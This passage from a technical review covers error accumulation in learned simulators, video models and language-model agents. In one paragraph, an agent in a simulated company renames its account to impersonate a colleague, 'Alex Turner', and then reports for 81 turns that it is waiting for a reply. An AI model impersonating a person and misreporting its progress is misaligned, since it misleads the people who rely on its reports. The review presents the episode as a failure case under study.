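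The two pairs of weights differ only slightly, but the one-step weights make the longest wave in the data, which spans 30 grid points, grow by 4.2% per prediction step, compared with 0.9% for the other pair. Over 100 prediction steps, the wave grows by a factor of 62 with the one-step weights and 2.5 with the other pair. One-step training produces such weights because two weights can't preserve waves of every length. The shortest waves in the data shrink by about 6% per prediction step, and raising both weights reduces that shrinkage but makes long waves grow. The one-step weights have a lower relative error than the other pair after one step (0.036 versus 0.046) but a higher one after 20 prediction steps (0.74 versus 0.51).

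Unfamiliar inputs matter little here because the model applies the same multiplication and addition to every input. Unrolled training helps this model by reducing how much it amplifies errors.

In a harder test, the wave moves 10.5 grid cells per prediction step and the model is a small neural network (a ResNet). Koehler and colleagues first gave every network 10,000 updates. Because an update on a 15-step rollout takes roughly fifteen times as much computation as a one-step update, they then repeated the test with about the same computing time for each network. The table gives median relative errors over 50 random seeds, first for equal updates, then for equal computing time.

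| Prediction steps per training rollout | Error after 1 | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 / 0.001 | over 1 / 0.011 | over 1 / 0.95 | over 1 / over 1 |
| 5 | 0.005 / 0.003 | 0.021 / 0.014 | 0.14 / 0.69 | over 1 / over 1 |
| 10 | 0.006 / 0.005 | 0.022 / 0.019 | 0.093 / 0.088 | 0.20 / 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.015 / 0.015 | 0.050 / 0.050 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.30 / 0.30 |

When both networks get the same number of training updates, the one trained on single steps produces rollouts that fail within ten prediction steps. When both get the same computing time, the one-step network beats the one trained on 15-step rollouts for at least the first 20 prediction steps. Much of unrolling's apparent advantage at short range therefore came from extra computing time. Unrolling still helps at long range. With equal computing time, the one-step network's first prediction is fifteen times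 as accurate as the 15-step network's, but its rollouts still fail by prediction step 50.

The extra computing time also made some long-range predictions worse. The network trained on five-step rollouts reduced its one-step error from 0.005 to 0.003, but its error after 50 prediction steps rose from 0.14 to 0.69. The ten-step network was better at 50 steps but worse at 100. A developer who kept training these networks and tracked only the one-step loss would have seen steady improvement and missed the growing long-range errors.

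Koehler and colleagues also tested diverted-chain training, a variant of unrolled training in which a conventional solver computes the correct next state from whatever state the network has reached, much as the expert in DAgger supplies the right action for the learner's own states. Ordinary unrolled training uses the recorded trajectory as its target even after the rollout has left it. On the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves, the median error after 100 prediction steps was 2.33 with one-step training, 0.89 with five-step unrolling and 0.18 with the solver's corrections. The network trained with solver corrections had a slightly higher one-step error than the network trained on single steps, 0.0040 compared with 0.0036.

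Giving the model correct answers for the states it generated clearly helped there. On two other equations, one of them chaotic, the variant did better than one-step training after 100 prediction steps but worse than ordinary unrolling. The variant also doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift, because gradients still pass through the whole rollout. The benefit of unrolling also depends on the type of network. In a two-dimensional version of the moving wave, five-step unrolling cut a ResNet's average rollout error from 0.27 to 0.11 but a Fourier network's only from 0.153 to 0.135.

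### Turbulent gas with four kinds of training

*Small Models, Strong Priors* (Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris, 2026) compared the methods on a turbulent layer where hot and cold gas mix. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a network trained on one-step predictions in different ways. The errors below are medians, normalised by the variance, so predicting the mean gives an error of about 1.

| Fine-tuning | 1 prediction step | Steps 2–8 | Steps 9–26 | Steps 27–56 |
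|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.380 | 0.787 | 1.024 |
| Scheduled sampling, 8-step rollouts | 0.151 | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.874 |
| Full unrolling, 4 steps | 0.149 | 0.319 | 0.711 | 0.931 |
| Full unrolling, 8 steps | 0.160 | 0.319 | 0.646 | 0.897 |
| Pushforward, 4 steps | 0.163 | 0.351 | 0.678 | 0.900 |
| Pushforward, 8 steps | 0.185 | 0.371 | 0.678 | 0.966 |

Pushforward gives the clearest result. With four-step rollouts, it raised one-step error by 11% compared with no fine-tuning but lowered rollout error by 8%, 14% and 12% in the three windows, so better one-step predictions can't explain the improvement. The other methods are harder to interpret because the change in their one-step error depends on how it is measured. Scheduled sampling, for example, raised the median normalised error by 3% but lowered the mean squared error by 5%.

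With eight-step pushforward, the one-step penalty grew to 26% and most of the benefit at short range disappeared. After seven predictions on a turbulent flow, the model's input may be so far from the true state that the recorded next state is no longer a sensible target.

Sankaran and colleagues chose scheduled sampling for their other experiments, but its lead over full unrolling is small. They also tested unrolling with adjustable weights, which is the same as plain unrolling at one setting. At that setting, it scored 0.877 in the last window, while their eight-step unrolled model scored 0.897. If both used eight-step rollouts, a gap of 0.02 can arise without any difference in method.

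Some of the long-range gain may be blur. If the original model's forecasts have the right variance, shrinking them towards the mean would be enough to lower the error from 1.024 to 0.88, nearly the best result in the last column. The same calculation for steps 9–26 gives 0.72, and every method in the table beat that, so part of the improvement there is probably real. (The calculation is rough, since the figures are medians and the original model's variance may be wrong.)

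Sankaran and colleagues fine-tuned a network with 1.2 million weights on each of eight physical systems. One-step error rose on all eight, while error in the last window fell on six of the seven with long enough recordings. With a network of 9.5 million weights, last-window error fell on only four of the seven. On thermal convection, the larger network's long-range error rose from 1.17 to 1.48, even though they had stopped fine-tuning early because further training made the rollouts diverge more. They argue that fine-tuning increases one-step errors but reduces how much the model amplifies them, and that a chaotic system's largest Lyapunov exponent limits how far amplification can fall.

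### How long the training rollouts should be

*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part theoretical explanation of why not to train over the full horizon, even if longer training rollouts help at long range.

The first concerns which weights are best. Take the weights that minimise the loss over a short training horizon $T_l$, and nearby weights that minimise it over a longer one, $T_h$. Changing the weights slightly changes every prediction slightly, and the system amplifies those changes over the rest of the rollout. The long-horizon loss is therefore much steeper than the short-horizon loss along the path between the two solutions. In a chaotic system, the ratio grows like

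$$e^{\lambda (T_h - T_l)} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. For a system that repeats in a cycle, it grows in proportion to $T_h - T_l$. Moving from the short-horizon solution to the long-horizon one costs a little accuracy at short range and gains much more at long range. With the Lorenz system's exponent of 0.9, five extra time units correspond to a factor of about 90.

The second part shows why the same steepness makes the better solution hard to find. The system and the model both stay within bounds, so the loss is bounded too, and a steep loss curve must keep turning back down. The number of peaks and valleys along a line between two sets of weights therefore grows with the training horizon, exponentially for a chaotic system. Gradient descent works badly on such a surface, which in the limit of an infinite horizon becomes a fractal with no usable gradient.

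These results assume a deterministic, fully observed system, plenty of data, and a model that is already close to the truth. They describe how the effects scale, but don't predict their size for a particular network. The exception is when the model can represent the system exactly. Short and long training horizons then share the same perfect solution, and a longer horizon only makes it harder to find. Aceituno and colleagues give the example of fitting unknown parameters in equations of the correct form. According to their theory, the shortest possible training horizon is best for that problem when there is no noise.

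Neural networks are rarely in that position. The researchers trained networks on the Lorenz system, a double pendulum, a chaotic food web and a simple cycle, varying only the training horizon. In each case, error fell and then rose as the training horizon increased. The best training horizon was longer than one step but rarely equal to the test horizon. The same pattern appeared in tests five steps ahead on simulated climate data, measured sea-surface temperatures and Amazon's share price, though the share-price results were much more scattered. The experiments support the general argument better than the exact rates it predicts. For the chaotic food web, for example, the gradients grew linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

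In the food-web system, the best training horizon also increased with the computing time available, so a developer who compares horizons in short training runs will tend to pick one that is too short for the final run. Aceituno and colleagues tried lengthening the horizon gradually while lowering the learning rate. This schedule beat one-step training on all their simulated systems, and it beat the best fixed horizon on the cyclic systems but not on the more chaotic ones. Koehler and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a model that had only two weights. For very long rollouts, their optimiser converged reliably only when it started from the solution for a slightly shorter rollout.

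### Training against earlier failures

Zhang and colleagues designed HERO to make better use of short training rollouts. It trains on five-step rollouts and saves a copy of the network every 2,000 training steps. For each example, it compares a rollout from the saved copy, one from the current network, and one from the current network started from a slightly perturbed state. It picks the worst of the three and adds a penalty that shrinks as the current rollout becomes more accurate than that worst rollout.

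In tests over 200 prediction steps, error began to grow later with pushforward training than with one-step training, but then grew in a similar way. HERO's error grew more slowly. On two-dimensional turbulence, the relative errors after 100 prediction steps were 13.6 for one-step training, 6.3 for pushforward and 4.1 for HERO. All three are worse than predicting zero everywhere, which gives a relative error of 1, so the methods differed in how badly their rollouts diverged. After 200 prediction steps on a flow less viscous than the training data, the relative errors were 1.2 for HERO and 2.3 for one-step training.

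Pushforward usually lowered the one-step error in these tests as well, for example from 0.043 to 0.018 on Burgers' equation. The results therefore don't show whether the models got better at handling wrong inputs or at predicting in general. One exception is an attention-based network on a three-dimensional flow, whose one-step error rose slightly, from 0.0731 to 0.0736, while its 100-step error fell from 7.8 to 6.1.

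HERO's gains are puzzlingly large given its formula. The penalty can only change how much each example counts during training, and with the published settings it raises that weight by at most 2%. Yet the 100-step error was about a third lower than with the best competing method on all six main benchmarks. In one control, the network served as its own comparison, which gives every example the same extra weight of about 1%. That version still had a 9% lower 100-step error than pushforward on turbulence.

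The baselines may also be weak. On Burgers' equation, the one-step Fourier network had an average error of 0.526 over 100 prediction steps, compared with 0.138 for HERO. Koehler and colleagues' one-step Fourier network had an error of 0.070 on their version of the task. The two papers may use different coefficients or network sizes, but if the tasks match, ordinary one-step training can do better than HERO's published result.

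### Video generators trained on their own frames

In video, many different next frames can be right. Most current generators are diffusion models, which remove noise in stages. *Bias-Constrained Diffusion Schedules for PDE Emulations* (Le Cleï, Thuerey and Zhu, 2026) explains why unrolled training of these models takes so much computation. A single prediction can take tens to hundreds of passes through the network, and a training rollout repeats this for every prediction. Errors also accumulate within each prediction, since every stage of noise removal starts from the output of the one before. For fluid simulators, Le Cleï and colleagues adjust the noise levels so that a few passes approximate the full process well enough, and then train on rollouts of these faster predictions.

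Self Forcing (Huang et al., 2025) similarly reduces the computation needed to train a video model on its own outputs. During training, the model generates a whole clip a few frames at a time, using only a few denoising steps for each group of frames and conditioning on the frames it has already generated. Training pushes the distribution of finished clips towards that of real videos or of a larger pretrained generator, because there is no correct clip to compare with frame by frame. Gradients pass through only one denoising step in each group and don't flow back into earlier frames, which resembles pushforward training with a different loss.

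The training clips last about five seconds, so the model never trains on the frames it would produce after a minute. A slow drift can also be too small within a clip for the loss to correct. If brightness rises by 1% per second, it is 5% too high at the end of a training clip and 82% too high after a minute. The input also changes in long videos, because a model with limited memory has to drop its oldest frames, which may never happen in a short clip. Huang and colleagues found that videos flickered when the first frame dropped out of the input, and they reduced the flicker by hiding the opening frames during part of training. They still reported declining quality in videos much longer than the training clips.

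Wu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models*, measured how much old generated frames can degrade the output of models that predict what a robot's camera will record after a series of actions. These models normally keep every generated frame in their input. The researchers instead kept only the real opening observations and the six most recent steps. They changed no weights, so the model's one-step loss on true inputs stayed the same.

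On one robot dataset, discarding the old frames reduced LPIPS, a measure of visual difference from the true video, from 0.390 to 0.143. On three others, LPIPS fell by roughly a fifth. The same model weights can produce very different rollouts depending on which of the model's outputs are fed back to it. Wu and colleagues also found that the share of attention on the most recent frame fell as the input grew longer. They don't claim to have separated the effect of errors in the old frames from the effect of a long input. On the first dataset, their software also renumbered the remaining frames, which kept positions within a smaller range. Replacing the old generated frames with true ones, at the same length and positions, would show how much of the harm comes from the errors.

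### What these experiments cannot isolate

Most of these training changes alter several things at once. Longer rollouts use more computing time per update, and fine-tuning adds training that the original model didn't receive. For the turbulent gas, Sankaran and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning added 2.7 hours to the smaller network's 5.3 hours of training and doubled the larger network's 8.9 hours. They don't report a control that uses the same extra time for one-step training. Such a control matters because, in Koehler and colleagues' experiments, extra training time alone delayed the one-step network's failure from before prediction step 10 to around step 50.

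The optimiser also behaves differently, because gradients from a long rollout can be many times larger than those from a single prediction. Sankaran and colleagues, like many developers, scale down any gradient above a fixed size. This can affect long rollouts more often, so a method may do better because its effective learning rate suits the problem.

Even the pushforward result on turbulent gas, which can't come from better one-step accuracy, doesn't separate the effect of distribution shift from that of amplification. Training on inputs that contain the model's own errors brings such inputs into the training distribution and also teaches the model to reduce those errors. Noise injection could help separate the two effects, because training with random noise lowers amplification even though the noise doesn't resemble the model's own errors.

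A cleaner experiment would start from one checkpoint and continue training in four ways for the same computing time: on true inputs, on true inputs with random noise as large as the model's own errors, on self-generated inputs without gradients through the rollout, and on self-generated inputs with gradients through the rollout. None of these papers reports all four. After training, a conventional solver could compute the correct next step from each state the models reach, which would let researchers measure new errors separately from amplified old ones.

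## Experiments on language models carrying out long tasks

Researchers can study how past errors affect a language model without retraining it, because the model's earlier outputs are ordinary text in its input. They can correct every earlier mistake, or insert new ones, and see how the next answer changes. Much of this work responds to a short argument that long outputs must fail.

### The argument that errors compound

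PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the argument from slides by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Each token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If $p = 1 - e$ is the chance that a token is right, then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ tokens right}) = p^n ,$$

which falls exponentially with length. The same formula applies to larger steps, such as the actions of an agent.

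*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three premises of the argument: every step has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and there is no recovery, so a single mistake spoils the whole output. LeCun's slide includes the words "assuming independence of errors", and he called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

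If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, it has a 50% chance of completing $n = \ln(1/2)/\ln p$ steps without an error. That is about 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 at $p = 0.999$. At $p = 0.99$, the model can complete only 22 steps with a success rate of 80%, and only one step with a success rate of 99%.

With a 1% error rate per token, a text of 1,000 tokens would be entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts, which can be read as showing that long outputs are hopeless. Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same calculation. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times as long, even though it looks like a small gain on a test of single steps. Each doubling of task length, such as those measured by the testing organisation METR, needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, first from 99% to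 99.5% and then to about 99.75%.

Under both readings, single-step accuracy is awkward to measure. On a test of 1,000 steps, a model with $p = 0.999$ makes 1 mistake on average and a model with $p = 0.9995$ makes 0.5. Their scores would hardly differ, but the second model completes tasks twice as long.

### A model with recovery

Miranda suggests comparing $p^n$ with a model that has two states, on track and off track. Suppose a system on track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and a system off track recovers with probability 0.2. If $w_t$ is the chance of being off track after $t$ steps, then

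$$w_{t+1} = 0.8\,w_t + 0.01\,(1-w_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{0.01}{0.21}\,\big(1 - 0.79^t\big).$$

The probability of being in error reaches 4.3% after ten steps and levels off near 5%. The chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%, the same as without recovery. The success rate at 100 steps is therefore 37% if any mistake ruins the task, but about 95% if only the final state matters. In the latter case, making the task longer barely changes the success rate.

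Recovery limits the accumulation of errors here, much as an amplification below 1 does in a simulator, but it has to be frequent. If the probabilities of making an error and of recovering from one are both 0.01 per step, the probability of being in error is 43% after 100 steps and approaches 50%.

*Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that text unlike the training data is not necessarily an error, since it can still be coherent and true.

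### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy and a computer can check every answer. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The model doesn't need to plan or know any facts, so any mistakes are errors in carrying out the instructions.

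They define three measures:

- Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the update at a given step is right, whether or not the total before it was right.
- Turn accuracy is the same thing for a whole turn, which can contain several steps if the model receives several words at once.
- Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake at all up to that point.

For example, if the total should be 50 but the model reports 40, and it then adds 7 and reports 47, the first update is wrong and the second is right, because turn accuracy counts only new errors. The old error stays in the total at 10, as with $L = 1$ in the basic recurrence.

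Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect at the first step. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99% would have lasted 69 turns, and a fall below 50% by turn 15 means an average of less than 95.5% per turn. (Malformed answers count as mistakes too, and for most models they affected around a tenth of samples.)

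Models looked up numbers and did addition almost perfectly over many turns when tested on each separately, with no running total to keep. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

### Planting mistakes in the history

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so the error rate was not constant, as had been assumed. Accuracy could fall because the input gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no mistakes, any drop since the first turn comes from length. Any further drop as the chosen error rate rises comes from the mistakes in the history, an effect called self-conditioning.

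Both effects appeared in the experiments. Larger models stayed more accurate as the history grew longer, and when that history was correct, models of over 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, had close to perfect accuracy at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell as the number of planted mistakes grew, so scale alone did not remove self-conditioning.

However, self-conditioning cannot explain the collapse in task accuracy within 15 turns. Task accuracy counts only runs without mistakes, and before the first mistake the history contains no errors for the model to imitate. Under any assumptions, the probability of a run without mistakes is the product of the accuracies at each turn, given that all earlier turns were correct. Self-conditioning affects the turns after the first mistake, so it matters for tasks that tolerate some errors or allow recovery.

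Giving the model only its most recent turns reduced the problem, much as discarding old generated frames improved the robot video models. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total and the new word. Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first, then filled their context windows because the checking produced so much text.

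*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measures performance on each part of a similar task separately. Qwen3-8B received 400 records, one per message, and had to number each record, add two integers and notice whether the record's code had appeared before. It made no numbering errors over 8,000 steps. Its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second, partly because some repeats in the second half came 150 or 300 steps after the original.

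Serval then changed one of the model's own record numbers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. With a reminder of the true count before every message, it returned to the true count in all 20 runs, typically after one step. Under the definitions of Sinha and colleagues, continuing from a wrong number is not a new mistake, so this result shows a failure to recover, not self-conditioning. Irrelevant text before each message also made the count fail in every run, even without a planted error. Accuracy in adding the integers fell much less, if at all.

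### Thinking before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the Qwen3 result. First, reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the task right, which may weaken their tendency to continue patterns in the text. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. If the second explanation is right, the models avoided the influence of earlier errors by ignoring their earlier answers, which would not help in a task that depends on those answers.

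Reasoning also lengthened the sums that models could do within a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers reliably. With it, the longest sums that models got right at least 80% of the time were:

| Model (2025) | Numbers added in one turn | Error rate per number, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
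| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the figures illustrate the optimistic reading of $p^n$. If the error rate is constant, the first and last models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per number but by a factor of 18 in length.

Later work disputes that reasoning fully protects models from errors in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem and asked them to check the attempts and write a new solution. One wrong attempt cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18% on a set of hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Even when models were told that the attempt was wrong, accuracy still dropped sharply on most tests.

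The strongest models were much less affected. GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same problems and Gemini 3 Pro's score did not change, though GPT-5 lost almost six points on the 2025 competition. These sets contain only 10 and 13 problems, so the small differences mean little. The set-up also differs from a running sum, because a failed attempt at the same problem gives the model a wrong method to copy. On an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions resembled the failed ones more closely than solutions written from scratch did.

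Two other papers support the finding that errors in the context cause more errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) edited models' earlier answers in a long output. Length and earlier errors both lowered later accuracy, and adding errors lowered it more than removing them raised it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how well models solved each problem with and without mistakes in earlier turns. After two mistakes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.30 for Gemma2 9B, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After ten mistakes, it was about zero for Gemma2 9B, so the model's accuracy without mistakes no longer predicted which problems it would solve. However, the correlation would also be near zero if the model failed nearly every problem after ten mistakes.

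### Errors that cluster

If errors are independent, voting can make them rare. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, and a developer takes the majority answer from three separate attempts at each step. The error rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.03%, and the task length the model completes half the time rises from 69 steps to about 2,300. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. It gave each move to a separate model call, collected votes until one answer led by a set margin, and completed more than a million moves without an error.

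Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 at some step, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and more votes lower that further. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. Most moves had error rates near zero, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves in the larger puzzles wrong more than half the time. The hard moves differed between models, so the puzzle alone didn't determine which moves were hard.

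The puzzle takes 143 moves with 11 checkers on each side. At that size, o4-mini solved it 14% of the time when it made each move in a separate call, and 76% of the time with voting. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. These changes raised the success rate to 100%. Making each move in a separate call keeps old mistakes out of the context, but also removes the surrounding moves that could expose a new mistake.

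Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, give a different account of why a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. They suppose that small internal errors build up in proportion to the length $c$ of the task, and that a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. If there are two independent directions in which the errors can build up, their formula for the chance of a fully correct answer becomes

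$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)} ,$$

where $r$ is a noise rate. Choosing $r$ so that accuracy is 50% at 69 steps allows a direct comparison:

| Steps | $p^n$ with $p = 0.99$ | Threshold formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 35 | 70% | 93% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 138 | 25% | 16% |
| 690 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

If the threshold formula is right, tests on short tasks give almost no warning of failure on longer ones, because accuracy stays near 100% and then drops quickly as tasks get longer. The general formula, in which the number of directions can vary, fitted most results well across eight tasks, such as addition and reversing a list, and about 200,000 prompts. Some of that success is unsurprising, since the formula has two adjustable numbers and $p^n$ has only one. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did fit once the prompt specified a method. Raju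 and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been switching between methods for numbers of different lengths.

### A hash by hand

The no-recovery premise holds almost exactly for computing a cryptographic hash, because one wrong digit changes the whole result. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute the MD5 hash of a short text through 196 dependent calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next.

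On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were right. Under the $p^n$ model, that corresponds to 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs on the same servers produced no answer, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the accuracy per call to 99.2%. Some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers had aborted, so a fair figure lies between these two estimates.

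The failures were far from independent. Nearly half of the runs without an answer stopped within the first 24 calls, and seven long runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds of the calculation. The success rate also fell sharply when the model's earlier reasoning was not returned to it at every turn, and putting the same words into its visible messages instead did not help. By contrast, models did well on the running sum even though the software deleted their earlier reasoning. Accuracy per step therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

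### From artificial tasks to agents

Because their task was artificial, Sinha and colleagues could generate new dictionaries at will, so no model had seen the answers in training, and they could plant any number of mistakes without changing anything else. But unlike a running sum, which has only one right path, real tasks have many, their steps vary in difficulty, and the environment often reveals an error. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks. They also note that their task accuracy gives no credit for correcting a mistake.

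They read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. For example, some agents kept rewording the same fruitless search. This is weak evidence, since an agent may repeat a failed action either because the old failure is in its context or because it has no better idea. Only an experiment that edits the agent's history could distinguish these causes.

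In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, often within a few steps. The recovery rate ranged from 33% for a GPT-5 web agent to 66% for the best desktop agent.

If a model can recover from half of its errors but each of the others permanently ruins the task, $p^n$ still applies, with the rate of permanent errors in place of the total rate. At 1% errors per step, the length completed half the time only doubles, from 69 steps to 138. The flat 5% in the two-state model holds only if every error remains correctable.

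Older errors seem harder to correct. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six computer-use models noticed between 20% and 38% of their own failures without a hint, on average 9 to 42 steps late. No model recovered when it had to take over a task 25 steps after the error.

*SecondChance* (2026) sets a stricter standard for recovery than Duan and colleagues, who count an error as resolved once the immediate obstacle is gone. The best model it tested, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with a repair plan. Task success is a poor substitute for this measure because, in one environment, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place.

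The information needed to correct an error is often available. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

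Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a file was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A count of wrong steps would miss most of this failure, because waiting would have been reasonable if the message had gone to the right person.

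### Next-word loss and longer texts

Researchers in text generation had studied the same problem for years under the name exposure bias. Bengio and colleagues found that scheduled sampling improved image captions. In their speech-recognition test, the model trained only on true inputs was the best at predicting the next label from the true earlier labels, but the worst when it had to rely on its own predictions. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) analysed text generation as imitation learning and found that errors accumulated as models wrote, which made the text worse. It also found that perplexity (the exponential of the next-word loss) did not capture this accumulation.

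This is compatible with the exact sum for log loss, which puts no limit on how bad a text becomes after it goes wrong. The sum also shows that a larger error on long texts need not come from feeding a model its own words. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compared the probabilities that GPT-2 models gave to whole sentences with the true probabilities. On long sentences, the error was larger than the average error per token multiplied by the number of tokens. The models were scoring sentences given to them, so their own mistakes never entered the input. Longer sentences are typically rarer, and the models were less accurate on rare sentences.

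An average over all words can also hide errors in the few that matter most. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the reliability of a long text depends on a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns. If a text contains 20 of these, each with a 1% chance of error, and mistakes elsewhere are negligible, it has an 82% chance of being right whether it has 1,000 words or 10,000. The proposal combines other people's findings, and nobody has yet fitted it to a single set of data.

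Fang and colleagues found that perplexity on the roughly 9% of tokens that depend strongly on distant context had a correlation of −0.96 with performance on downstream tasks, while the correlation for the other 91% was close to zero. They studied how well models use long inputs, so their results don't show whether perplexity on the same tokens would predict the quality of long outputs.

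## Comparisons of short and long rollouts across trained simulators

Simulators allow a more direct comparison than text does, because a rollout can be checked against a true sequence at every horizon. Park and colleagues tested how well accuracy over a short rollout predicts accuracy over a long one in a benchmark of seven models. FNO (a Fourier network) and DeepONet learned each physical system from scratch. DPOT, GPhyT, Poseidon and Walrus were pretrained on large collections of simulations, then fine-tuned on each new system. VICON kept its weights fixed and received examples in its input, so the counts below exclude it.

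All seven datasets are two-dimensional. Four contain flows that interact with a solid object: a cylinder, an actively controlled cylinder, an airfoil, and a structure that the fluid moves. The other three cover a reaction between two chemicals, an incompressible flow, and gases mixing after a shock. The shock simulations were too short for a long window. For each of the other six systems, the researchers trained every model on four amounts of data, from one simulation up to 32 or 64, which gives 24 combinations of system and data and 144 trained configurations. Each configuration has one variance-normalised error for the short window and one for the full window. The short window is already a rollout of up to 11 frames, so the benchmark doesn't directly compare one-step validation loss with error on long rollouts.

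### Errors grew, but the best model usually stayed best

Error was higher over the full window in 140 of the 144 configurations, and the median ratio $G$ was 2.04. Some increase is unsurprising, since the full window only adds later frames. The four exceptions were all DeepONet models that were already worse than a flat forecast over the short window. What matters more is how many models remained usable:

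| | Short window | Full window |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations better than a flat forecast (error below 1) | 104 of 144 | 53 of 144 |
| Configurations that diverged (error above 10) | 0 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Combinations of system and data in which the best model's error was below 0.5 | 20 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

All 12 configurations that diverged were versions of DPOT or GPhyT, and none had trained on the largest amount of data. Their short-window errors were of little use in predicting the divergence. On the controlled cylinder with 16 training simulations, GPhyT had the second-lowest short-window error, 0.52, but a full-window error of about a trillion. FNO had a short-window error of 0.75 and a full-window error of 1.27.

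Short-window error was a much better guide to which model to choose. In 18 of the 24 combinations, the model with the lowest short-window error also had the lowest full-window error. In four of the other six, its full-window error was within 20% of the lowest. In the remaining two, GPhyT had the lowest short-window error, but its full-window error was 66% above the lowest on the controlled cylinder with 64 training simulations and about 80,000 times the lowest on the plain cylinder with one training simulation.

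These 24 combinations aren't independent tests. Walrus won 15 of the 18 cases in which the same model was best on both short and long rollouts, so much of the result reflects one model's strength at both lengths.

Below first place, the order was less stable. The six models form 15 pairs, which gives 360 comparisons over the 24 combinations. Of these, 104 reversed between the short and full windows, whereas about 180 would have reversed if the short window had contained no information. GPhyT was involved in 61 of the reversals. Comparisons that included it reversed 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while those among the other five models reversed 18% of the time.

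Short-window error can identify the best model and still say little about usable accuracy because choosing requires only the order of the errors. Since a model's full error is its short error times its own $G$, two models A and B compare as

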